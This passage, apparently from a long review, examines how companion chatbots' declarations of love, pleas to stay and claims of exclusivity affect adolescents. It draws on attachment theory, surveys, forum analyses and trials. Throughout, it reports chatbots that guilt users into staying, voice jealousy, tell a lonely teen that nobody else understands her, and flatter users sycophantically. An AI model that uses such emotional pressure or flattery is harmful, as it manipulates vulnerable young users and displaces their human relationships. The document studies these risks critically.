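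Erikson also described teenage love as partly a way to see oneself reflected in someone else, which he thought was why so much of it consisted of talking. A chatbot can talk all night, and Maya may like hearing that Kai loves her partly because it seems to show her what she is like. But she learns little about herself from it, because Kai would have said the same to anyone. If Priya told Maya that she was unfair to her mother, Maya would learn more from that than from another compliment.

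Expressions of exclusivity fit what the psychologist David Elkind in 1967 called the "personal fable", adolescents' belief that their feelings are unique and that nobody else can understand them. He thought it arose because they had only recently learned to think about other people's thoughts, and often assumed that everyone was thinking about them. When Kai says "I'm the only one who really gets you", it agrees that other people don't understand the user and presents itself as the only exception.

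Elkind expected young people to outgrow the fable through close relationships, as they discovered that others had felt much the same suffering and excitement. Kai's invented story about eating lunch alone imitates that discovery, but Maya learns from it only that Kai understands her. If Kai also claimed that nobody else understands her, that would discourage her from finding out whether Priya has ever eaten alone too.

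A later review by Lesa Rae Vartanian (2000) found little support for Elkind's claim that these beliefs are a distortion produced by new reasoning abilities. Adolescents who feel misunderstood may be right. Matthew Aalsma, Daniel Lapsley and Daniel Flannery (2006) studied 561 American pupils and found that a strong sense of being unique was associated with more depression and suicidal thinking. The feeling therefore seems more like a sign of distress in some adolescents than a harmless phase that everyone goes through. If so, a chatbot's claim that "nobody else understands you" will be most convincing to the teenagers who most need help from other people.

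### First romances as practice

First relationships are often short and unhappy. Kara Joyner and Richard Udry (2000) found that American teenagers who began a romance became somewhat more depressed over the following year than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among girls. Psychologists still value these relationships because teenagers practise arguing, apologizing and saying no in them.

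Psychologist Thao Ha worries that chatbots will reduce this practice, according to an Arizona State University summary. Ha and her co-authors, including two high-school students, describe two risks. The first is "relational displacement", in which teenagers talk to AI instead of having difficult conversations with people. Young people told the researchers that they had gone to a chatbot for validation after arguing with a partner. The second is "maladaptive relational learning", in which constant agreement from a chatbot leads teenagers to expect the same from friends and partners. One of the students, Susana Ortega, said that someone who gets "full satisfaction on everything" doesn't learn from obstacles.

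Maya could learn something unhelpful from each of the three kinds of expression. She can keep Kai's love without effort. Its pleas may make saying goodnight seem unkind, and its jealousy might look like proof of devotion. She would learn little about making up after a quarrel, because Kai has no hurt feelings to mend and she can rewrite its persona if it keeps acting angry. She might still learn something useful by rehearsing a difficult conversation with it before having the real one.

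Missing time with friends may matter more than missing early romance. Joseph Allen and colleagues followed 165 young people from age 13 to 30 and found that skill with friends in adolescence predicted later satisfaction with their love lives better than early romantic experience did. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of their digital lives, which could show whether these losses occur.

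No known experiment has compared how adolescents and adults react to the same expression of love, need or exclusivity. The closest study used milder language. The most important part of the developmental explanations, that age makes a difference, therefore remains untested for chatbots.

### Two chatbots, 284 families

Kim and colleagues registered their study plan in advance and recruited 284 American parents with a child aged 11 to 15. Each parent sent the child a link to a separate survey. Parent and child both read the relational and transparent conversations with the ignored pupil, in random order, and rated each chatbot. The child chose the one they would want in real life, and the parent chose the one they would want for the child.

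The headline result is that 66.8% of adolescents and 53.4% of parents preferred the relational style. Those percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. Counting everyone gives a slightly different picture:

| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational chatbot | 59.5% | 49.6% |
| Transparent chatbot | 12.3% | 26.8% |
| Both equally good | 17.3% | 16.5% |
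| Neither | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Not sure | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The relational style is still the clear favourite in both groups, but almost one adolescent in ten rejected both chatbots, a higher share than among the parents. The gap between the generations is also hard to interpret because the two groups had different answer sheets. The parents' sheet described the relational chatbot as the friendly "best-friend" one and the transparent chatbot as the honest "helper", while the adolescents' sheet had only the letters A and B. Some parents may have chosen the transparent chatbot because the form called it honest.

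The adolescents' ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, favoured the relational chatbot throughout:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The largest gap is in emotional closeness, about 0.6 standard deviations after a conversation of fewer than 180 words. The study measured closeness with a single question, so it can't distinguish a reader who finds the chatbot warm from one who feels attached to it. Parents also rated the chatbots, but the paper analyses only the adolescents' ratings, so the data for a first comparison of how parents and adolescents react may already exist.

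### Were the chatbots equally helpful?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference of 0.41 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This matters because it implies that a developer could remove the affectionate wording without making the chatbot seem less helpful. But the paper counts a smaller difference in trust, 0.31 points, as significant.

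A simple check shows that something is wrong. The two helpfulness ratings had standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.14. If each child's two ratings were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

√((1.04² + 1.14²) / 284) ≈ 0.09

The observed gap is more than four times that. A direct comparison of the two averages would therefore find a clear difference, so the nonsignificant result must come from the statistical adjustments. The team's model also adjusted for characteristics such as age. Depending on how researchers enter age, such a model can estimate the difference for a child aged zero, which makes the estimate very uncertain. This is only a guess at the cause, but it fits the supplementary results, in which the gap in helpfulness was significant in four of the seven extra models, including those that adjusted for companion-app use or a diagnosis of anxiety.

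Adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, but the affection may not be the reason, because the transparent chatbot spoke so awkwardly. It told the pupil, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting", and cited research on teamwork. It asked no questions, whereas the relational chatbot asked whether the pupil wanted to talk about it. The pupil's own lines also differed between the two conversations. The study didn't include a transparent chatbot that spoke more naturally, for example by saying, "I'm an AI, so I can't know how that felt, but it sounds like a horrible afternoon. What happened?" It therefore can't separate the effect of honesty about being a machine from the effect of stiffness.

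### Who preferred the relational style

The researchers then compared the adolescents who chose each chatbot. The scores below come from standard questionnaires with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Measure | Chose relational | Chose transparent | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 | Parent |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 | Adolescent |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 | Adolescent |

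Those who chose the relational chatbot also had poorer relationships with their peers, by about 4 points, and reported slightly more social isolation. The difference in peer relationships was clear only compared with those who liked both chatbots equally, and no two groups differed significantly in isolation. Depression didn't differ significantly either, but parents answered the depression questions, and they may miss a low mood that their child hides.

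Children who chose the relational chatbot had almost exactly normal anxiety on average, while the 35 who chose the transparent chatbot were much less anxious than normal. The anxiety scores therefore give little support to the idea that troubled children choose the relational chatbot. The family scores fit that idea better, since the relational group fell a little below the norm, but chatbot choice accounted for only about 5% of the variation in those scores.

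The study is decent evidence that adolescents with weaker relationships are more likely to pick an affectionate chatbot, but it doesn't show that a given affectionate sentence affects them more. If anxious adolescents were especially sensitive to the relational wording, the gap between their two sets of ratings should have been wider than other adolescents'. In the supplementary models, the gap did not clearly differ between adolescents with and without a diagnosis of anxiety, depression or autism.

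Participants read about another pupil's bad day and did not chat with a companion themselves. Reading is much less emotionally demanding than confiding about one's own bad day, and a real relationship with a chatbot would also involve memory, repeated conversations and late nights. More than half of the parents had used a companion app, which suggests the sample was unusually enthusiastic. The researchers also couldn't verify that the child, rather than a parent, had filled in the child's survey.

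The relational chatbot never said "I love you", begged the pupil to stay or asked for secrecy, but it came closer to such language than the word "supportive" suggests. When the pupil said that the classmates didn't seem to care, it answered, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." With this reply, the chatbot expressed mild affection and compared itself favourably with the classmates. The chatbot then encouraged the pupil to talk to the classmates, which a possessive companion would not have done. Stronger declarations might attract adolescents more or might put them off, as the most emotional chatbot did in the month-long British trial.

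### What makes an adolescent vulnerable

"Vulnerable" can mean that an adolescent is more likely to seek out an affectionate chatbot, that the same words affect them more, or that they come to more harm. Nearly all the research on risk factors concerns who uses AI for comfort and who feels dependent on it, rather than who reacts most to a particular expression of love or need.

**Loneliness** has the most consistent support. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that emotional dependence was associated with loneliness and with anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about being abandoned. More than half of the studies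 used university students, and most collected data at only one point in time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, adult companion users who had few social ties and sought emotional support from a chatbot reported lower well-being.

**Anxiety and emotional abuse** have weaker links to dependence. Yang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,589 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14.6 for *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026). They adapted their measure of dependence from a questionnaire about craving a romantic partner, which makes the study unusually relevant here, although the questions were about AI in general. Dependence correlated at 0.21 with emotional abuse, which included neglect, and at 0.17 with anxiety. Anxiety accounted for about a sixth of the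 link between abuse and dependence.

Correlations of that size are little help in identifying which pupils are dependent. By a rough calculation that assumes both scores follow a bell curve, about 18% of the most mistreated tenth of pupils would be among the most dependent tenth, compared with 10% of pupils in general. The study didn't measure loneliness, which might explain part of the link.

**Autism** often comes up in discussions of companion chatbots. The concern is plausible, because an autistic teenager who finds other pupils confusing or unkind may value a patient listener, but the evidence is very thin. Kim and colleagues' sample included only 15 adolescents with an autism diagnosis. Their parents reported that they had poorer relationships with other young people, but these adolescents didn't rate either chatbot noticeably higher than the other participants did. Fifteen people are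 too few to rule out a difference in either direction.

Findings on **age and gender** are mixed. Dagnino and colleagues found that compulsive use was more common among younger people and males. In Kim and colleagues' study, younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, but they also found the transparent one slightly more likeable and helpful, so they may just have rated more generously. Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five measures, though the differences were small and boys were no more likely to choose it. A campaign that showed only lonely girls with AI boyfriends would overlook many of the adolescents at risk.

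An adolescent's risk can also change within a week. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on Aalto University researchers' interviews with 18 companion users, who often described turning to a chatbot when they were lonely, grieving or going through the breakdown of a relationship. Maya might have scored as low-risk on every questionnaire until her friends started the group chat without her.

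### Compensation and its alternatives

The usual explanation for these patterns is social compensation, the idea that people use technology to meet social needs that their offline relationships don't. It predicts that adolescents with the fewest or weakest relationships will be most drawn to companion chatbots. A rival idea from early internet research, known as "the rich get richer", predicts that sociable people will benefit most because they use new technology to extend their existing social lives.

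Most teenagers who had tried companions in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with real friends than with AI, so many seem to use companions in addition to friends. Adolescents who come for comfort are better described as compensating for something they lack. Nagata and colleagues cite research on young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning was associated with less of both. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* found that the wish to escape problems and the wish for social contact were the best predictors of AI dependence.

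Compensation explains why an adolescent starts using a chatbot, but not what happens afterward. A lonely boy might get through a bad term with the chatbot's help and then make friends. Or the chatbot might take up the time he would have spent making them, which researchers call social displacement. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to distinguish these outcomes.

### Does distress come before dependence?

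The best evidence on adolescents comes from Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*. They surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, whose average age was 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. They used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones:

- later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier depression
- later depression = c × earlier depression + d × earlier dependence

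The estimated effect of depression on later dependence (b) was 0.10. The effect of dependence on later depression (d) was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The results for anxiety were almost the same. A pupil who was one standard deviation more depressed in spring was therefore about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent by autumn. That extra dependence would in turn raise depression by only 0.002 standard deviations, so there was no sign of a downward spiral.

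Distressed pupils became more inclined to use AI for escape and company, and pupils with those motives became more dependent on it, as social compensation theory predicts. But each motive accounted for less than an eighth of the total effect, so most of the link between distress and dependence remains unexplained.

We can learn little about Kai from these results. The survey covered every kind of AI, including voice assistants such as Siri, and the chatbots pupils had then were far less persuasive than today's. The questionnaire's definition, as the paper gives it, lists ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't release until November 2022. The statistical model also can't separate changes within one pupil from lasting differences between pupils. A miserable home life, for example, might make a child depressed in spring and dependent on AI in autumn, without either causing the other. Nagata and colleagues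 conclude that symptoms more consistently come before heavy AI use than after it, but for adolescents they rely on this one study.

*Exploring the dynamic interactions between internet addiction, anxiety, and loneliness in adolescents* gives a reason for caution, because it used the same kind of model and found that internet addiction predicted later anxiety and loneliness. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI differs because it gives warm and steady feedback. They could be right, or half a year could have been too short for mild dependence on a voice assistant to cause harm.

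Longer studies of adults have found mixed results. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but their use didn't predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater use did predict greater loneliness. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. Broad measures are usually more reliable than single questions, so the results slightly favour the view that loneliness comes first.

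*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it heavily at the start tended to do so at the end, and heavy use at the end was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being. The team interprets this as chatbot use displacing time with people. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the chatbot use that supposedly reduced it. The same pattern would appear if people had lost touch with friends for another reason and then turned to Character.AI. The team also didn't test whether low well-being at the start led to heavier use later. Heavy users were less likely to return for the second survey, and although the team corrected for known differences, it is unknown how the 63% who didn't return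 were doing by then.

Support and harm can occur together. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots later became more anxious about dealing with people, and that this anxiety predicted loneliness. But feeling supported also directly predicted slightly less loneliness.

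Experiments avoid the problem of which came first because researchers assign the chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different voices and conversation topics for four weeks, and found no significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. The British trial also found no effect of warmth on emotional health. Neither trial included minors or a group without a chatbot, so they suggest only that using one style of chatbot rather than another for a month has little effect on the average adult.

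In adolescents, distress probably comes before dependence on chatbots. Dependence probably adds little or no distress on average, but this has been poorly tested on modern companions. Affectionate language may still be harmful. If lonely and anxious adolescents choose warm chatbots more often and return to them more, they will also receive more of those chatbots' pleas and possessive remarks, even if each message affects them no more than it affects anyone else.

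## Attachment, dependence and other effects on users

Three months after her friends left her out, Maya messages Kai when she wakes up and talks to it for an hour most nights. When she quarrels with her mother, she tells Kai first. She cried one Saturday when the app stopped working. She deleted the app during exam week, missed Kai badly for two days and then felt fine. She has since reinstalled it and keeps to half an hour a night.

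A teenage girl's aunt might call her feelings for a companion chatbot a crush, and a newspaper might call them an addiction. Psychologists would choose between the terms parasocial relationship, attachment, emotional dependence and behavioural addiction, which imply quite different things about her.

### Four terms for one bond

A parasocial relationship is a bond that only one side feels. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe audiences who felt they knew radio and television performers. Maya's bond with Kai fits this definition, assuming that Kai feels nothing. But *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites researchers who find the label too narrow, because a companion chatbot, unlike a newsreader, replies, remembers and adjusts to the user. Calling the bond parasocial also doesn't establish how strong Maya's feelings are or whether they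 harm her.

Attachment is more demanding. In the theory that John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed from studies of young children, an attachment figure serves four functions:

- **Proximity.** The person wants to stay close to it. Maya messages Kai as soon as she wakes.
- **Safe haven.** They turn to it when upset. Maya tells Kai about quarrels first.
- **Secure base.** It gives them the confidence to explore. Kai would serve this function if talking to it made Maya brave enough to confront the friends who excluded her, but so far it hasn't.
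- **Separation distress.** They are upset when they lose contact. Maya cried when the app stopped working.

Psychologists consider attachment healthy in large part because it provides a secure base. A toddler explores the playground more boldly with a parent on the bench. If Kai comforts Maya but never helps her explore, the bond gives her only part of what a good attachment would. Attachment is also to someone in particular. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, points out that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. If Maya would be just as content with any other character who was kind to her, she isn't attached to Kai.

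A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it to manage their feelings so much that the reliance is hard to control or crowds out other support. Maya can control her use, as exam week showed. But if she used to ring her aunt after a quarrel and now turns to Kai instead, Kai is crowding out other support and she is becoming dependent. Someone can be dependent without being attached, like a student who takes every worry to ChatGPT but would happily switch to Gemini.

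For behavioural addiction, many researchers use six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed:

| Component | What it means | Does it fit Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts and days | No. She thinks about Kai on the bus but not in art class |
| Mood modification | They use it to change how they feel | Yes, after most quarrels |
| Tolerance | They need more of it for the same effect | Unclear. Her chats grew from 20 minutes to an hour, but she may just enjoy them |
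| Withdrawal | They feel bad when they stop | Yes, for two days |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with people, school or their own conscience | Slightly. She was late for school twice |
| Relapse | They return to the old pattern after cutting down | No |

Two of these components of addiction, mood modification and withdrawal, also occur in ordinary relationships. A girl whose best friend moves abroad will miss her, and probably used to ring her to cheer herself up. These components are therefore weak evidence of addiction when the activity is talking to someone, or to something that seems like someone.

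Stricter definitions require loss of control and harm. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, normally for at least a year. There is no equivalent diagnosis for chatbots. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017) would also exclude behaviour that is a way of coping with another problem, so many of the lonely adolescents who cause most concern would not meet their definition. These adolescents may still need help, but mainly with their loneliness.

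### Whether the terms fit chatbot users

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they concluded that the bonds could be personally meaningful, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also criticised researchers for blurring separate concepts and grouping very different technologies together.

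The review shows a lack of evidence, so it doesn't rule out that some users are attached or addicted. Its studies date from 2010 to 2025 and include physical robots and scripted chatbots, so only some concern anything like Kai. The team also lost the records of its original search and had to reconstruct the list, which it describes as non-exhaustive.

Other researchers use the disputed terms freely. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects", and a summary from Harvard mentions a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Closeness, however, isn't one of the four functions of attachment. The editorial on irreplaceable AI describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the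 AI. Someone could therefore score highly without ever using a chatbot as a secure base.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides addiction into escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions. The distinction is useful whether or not the problem is called addiction, because only the companionship type clearly depends on a bond. For example, a boy who stays up until three writing battle scenes with a chatbot may have no feelings for any of the characters.

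The terminology for dependence is also inconsistent. Dagnino and colleagues found one 2025 study that classifies it as a recognized form of behavioural addiction and another from the same year that describes it as generally not severe enough to count. Labels can also be too broad to identify the people in trouble. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed "light to moderate dependence". Of 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate.

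Attachment seems a fair word for some users, who seek out a particular companion, go to it for comfort and grieve when it changes. It is harder to establish whether the companion also serves as a secure base, because users can report on a questionnaire that a chatbot makes them braver, but researchers can't tell from that whether they go out more. The evidence for addiction is weaker. Some people certainly want to stop and can't, but researchers have yet to show that their condition differs from compulsive internet use in general, or from depression in someone who also uses a chatbot.

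### What teenagers and parents write on forums

The most detailed evidence on adolescents comes from Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, Drexel University, 2026) analysed 318 posts written on the Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025 by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers found examples of all six components of Griffiths's model of addiction. Teenagers described losing sleep, falling behind at school and neglecting people they knew.

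Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that about a quarter of the posts mentioned using Character.AI for emotional or psychological support, while just over 5% mentioned using it for creative activities or entertainment. Namvarpour argues that the conflict, withdrawal and relapse in the posts suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use".

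This is surely right for some of the writers. But the team found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "quit", and the phrase "I can't live without". Searching for "craving" and "quit" selects for posts about withdrawal and failed attempts to stop. The six components appeared across the collection as a whole, so any one teenager may not have had all six. The university's plain-language definitions are also looser than Griffiths's. They describe conflict as wanting to carry on while feeling bad about overuse, which would fit how many people feel about watching television.

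The accounts of leaving are more surprising because the search terms didn't select for them. Teenagers stopped when they noticed the harm, when their offline lives improved or when the platform introduced restrictions that annoyed them. An adolescent who gradually stops after making a friend seems more likely to have been compensating for loneliness than to have been addicted.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a broader study published in September 2026 by members of the same Drexel team, grouped 17,053 quotations from 260 Reddit communities into 53 topics. The program that extracted the quotations had instructions to prioritize dependence, distress and loneliness, but comfort, exploring one's identity and rehearsing relationships still came up often enough to form their own topics. These benefits are probably not rare among the Reddit users studied, since they appeared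 even though the search prioritized problems.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) gives a better sense of proportion because it draws on more ordinary forums. It covers 1,489 posts about AI companions from two general forums for teenagers and 139 from six parenting forums. A language model coded the posts after the team had checked it against human coders.

| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
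|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Attachment and dependence was still the risk that teenagers raised most, but it appeared in only about a fifth of their posts, whereas the Character.AI study had selected for it. The similar figure for parents is weak evidence by itself, because with only 139 posts the margin of error is about six points either way. The difference over sexual content is far too large to be due to chance. Berkane and colleagues had planned to count attachment separately from compulsive use, but merged the two because they were hard to tell apart. The distinctions that are clear in Maya's case may be hard to draw from a four-line post.

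The researchers think the two groups differ because of what parents can see. Late nights leave signs outside the chat, and explicit messages stand out to a parent who reads the chat, but venting about a friend leaves no such signs and doesn't stand out. By the same reasoning, a parent who scrolls through Maya's chats would notice a sex scene but might read "I'm always here for you" as harmless.

Posts like these can show that an experience exists and how teenagers describe it, including details no questionnaire would have asked about, but not how common it is. The Character.AI forum had over 2.5 million members and the Drexel sample came from 291 of them, but dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a meaningful rate of dependence, since contented users have little reason to post about it and many unhappy ones stay silent. The posts also don't show what happened next. Of those 291 writers,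 92% appear only once, so a boy who wrote in despair may have been fine a month later. Berkane and colleagues' comparison doesn't show what any particular parent missed, because the parents in one forum are not the parents of the teenagers in the other.

### Trials with adults

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether chatbots relieve loneliness, in large part because researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbots with different alternatives.

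*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reports the most favourable results. A session with a companion chatbot reduced adults' loneliness about as much as a session with another person, but watching online videos didn't help. Loneliness also fell in a week-long experiment. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how capable the chatbot seemed.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a harder test by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues, who randomly assigned nearly 300 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a fellow first-year they didn't know, some chatted with a companion chatbot built to be warm and attentive, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. A fellow student can become someone to sit with at lunch,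 which a chatbot can't. The two sets of results are compatible if talking to a companion chatbot briefly relieves loneliness without addressing its cause.

A month-long experiment suggests that some chatbot conversations may worsen users' wellbeing. According to Fortune (2026), people who had personal conversations with a chatbot rated them more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. But they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suspects that such chats can prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots also found slightly worse emotional health among people who discussed emotional topics.

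By contrast, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI found no clear effect of topic in a trial with 981 adults. The trial compared nine versions of ChatGPT, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants exchanged over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use did not differ significantly between the versions. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so distress could have led them to use it more.

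Even a well-run trial of this size could miss harm to a vulnerable minority. Comparing text with one of the voices means comparing groups of about 327 people, and the margin of error is then roughly

1.96 × √(1/327 + 1/327) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations,

or somewhat less after adjusting for how people felt at the start. Suppose that a voice made 5% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial harm to them. The average would rise by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, far too little to detect.

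In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they went back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). If those coefficients are in standard deviations, the average participant in the 14-day group moved from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th, and later to about the 44th.

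The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see people. But 84% of them used AI mainly for productivity, so few can have been in love with it. They reported that without AI they asked other people for help, which gave them a reason to talk.

There appears to be no comparable trial of a companion chatbot with minors. The closest group studied is Li and colleagues' first-year students. Like them, Maya has just lost her place in a group, but she lives at home, sees the same classmates every day and has less freedom to find new ones.

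### Benefits and losses

The best-supported benefit is short-term comfort. Teenagers mention it far more often than parents do, and De Freitas's experiments show it in adults. The evidence for lasting support is weaker. Dolan mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey presumably missed people who had found Replika useless and stopped using it, and the two figures together suggest that people can feel supported by a chatbot and still be lonely.

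It is plausible that practicing difficult conversations with a chatbot helps adolescents have them with people, but this is almost untested. A shy boy can rehearse an apology with a chatbot ten times before he makes it. Forum posts aren't enough to tell whether he then apologizes better, or at all.

The evidence that chatbots displace human contact has become stronger, since Zhao and colleagues and the month-long experiment both found changes in how much time people spent with others. Neither result means that users abandon their friends, and some people have an AI romance alongside a human one. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 emerging adults, cites a survey of people aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

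The study's participants described better wellbeing, but also higher expectations of partners and less interest in finding a human one. Higher expectations can be helpful, since someone who gets used to kindness may be quicker to leave an unkind boyfriend. But it is unreasonable to expect a partner to be awake and cheerful at 3 a.m. With 16 people and no comparison group, the study can't show which kind of expectation is more common, or whether some participants chose a chatbot because they were already tired of dating.

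A larger set of experiments produced similar results. In a working paper listed by Stanford, Lujain Ibrahim and co-workers studied sycophantic AI with 3,075 participants, some of them for three weeks. After three weeks, those participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. This could matter more for adolescents than for adults, because friends they never ask for advice may never become close friends.

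Losing a companion can also hurt. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* covers an interview study of 25 Replika users. Updates and glitches had made their companions seem like someone else, and some users grieved and gave up the relationship. In another study in the review, users felt they were "losing a lifeline" when their companions were wiped. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that even study volunteers could grieve when their access ends.

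Yet platform restrictions were among the things that helped teenagers in the Drexel study stop using the chatbots. A restriction can distress a user who is attached to a chatbot and help one who already wanted to leave, and it may do both to the same person. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s must have had both effects. Researchers would learn more about separation distress by interviewing the teenagers it shut out than by giving adults another questionnaire.

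### Effects of the words and effects of the product

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of a chatbot saying "I love you" or "please don't go". To attribute an effect to these phrases, researchers have to change the wording and keep the rest of the product the same.

In experiments, the clearest effects are on how close users feel to the chatbot and whether they stay in the conversation. In the four-week British trial, warmer chatbots made adults feel more connected and sadder at the end of each week's conversations, but had no effect on their emotional health by the end of the trial. In a separate experiment, a chatbot's plea at the end of a conversation led users to send slightly more messages. No experiment has tested expressions of exclusivity in this way, so the idea that a chatbot separates users from their friends by telling them "I'm the only one who gets you" still rests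 on testimony and on research about abusive partners.

Some users feel cruel for logging off after a chatbot has said it is lonely. Because they themselves connect the guilt to the chatbot's words, this is better evidence of an effect than a correlation alone. The scoping review of mental health harms also lists Replika's "intense needs and demands" among the factors that may foster dependence. But people can be wrong about why they feel as they do, and some feel guilty towards chatbots that never complained.

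So far, loneliness and lost time with friends can be traced only to using a chatbot, not specifically to its expressions of love. People who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks benefited even though most had been using it for work, so a chatbot can displace part of someone's social life without declaring any feelings. Kai might have the same effect even if it never expressed love. In Ibrahim's experiments, participants increasingly preferred AI advice because it was sycophantic, and a chatbot can be sycophantic without showing affection, for instance by agreeing that Maya's mother is being unreasonable.

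Observation alone won't separate these causes, partly because chats are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents and simulated users to get around this lack of access. Court documents contain real conversations, but only from cases that led to a lawsuit. Simulated users can show what a chatbot tends to write to a lonely person, but not whether the chats make a person lonelier.

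A trial with three groups would do better. Researchers could give some adults an affectionate companion, some an equally attentive companion that never claims to love or need them, and some no chatbot. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the claims of love and need, while comparing the last two would show the effect of using a companion chatbot without them. The trial would have to be large and include many lonely people, or the average result would hide any effect on them, as in the trial by MIT and OpenAI.

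## When such language is manipulative

A message can be manipulative without doing harm. If Priya made Maya feel guilty until she revised for her maths test, Maya might get a better mark and still resent Priya's approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone, because it sometimes benefits its target. So whether Kai manipulates Maya depends on how Kai's messages influence her, and the lack of firm evidence that affectionate wording does lasting harm doesn't settle the question.

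### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and they would disagree about Kai's bedtime message, "I always think you won't come back."

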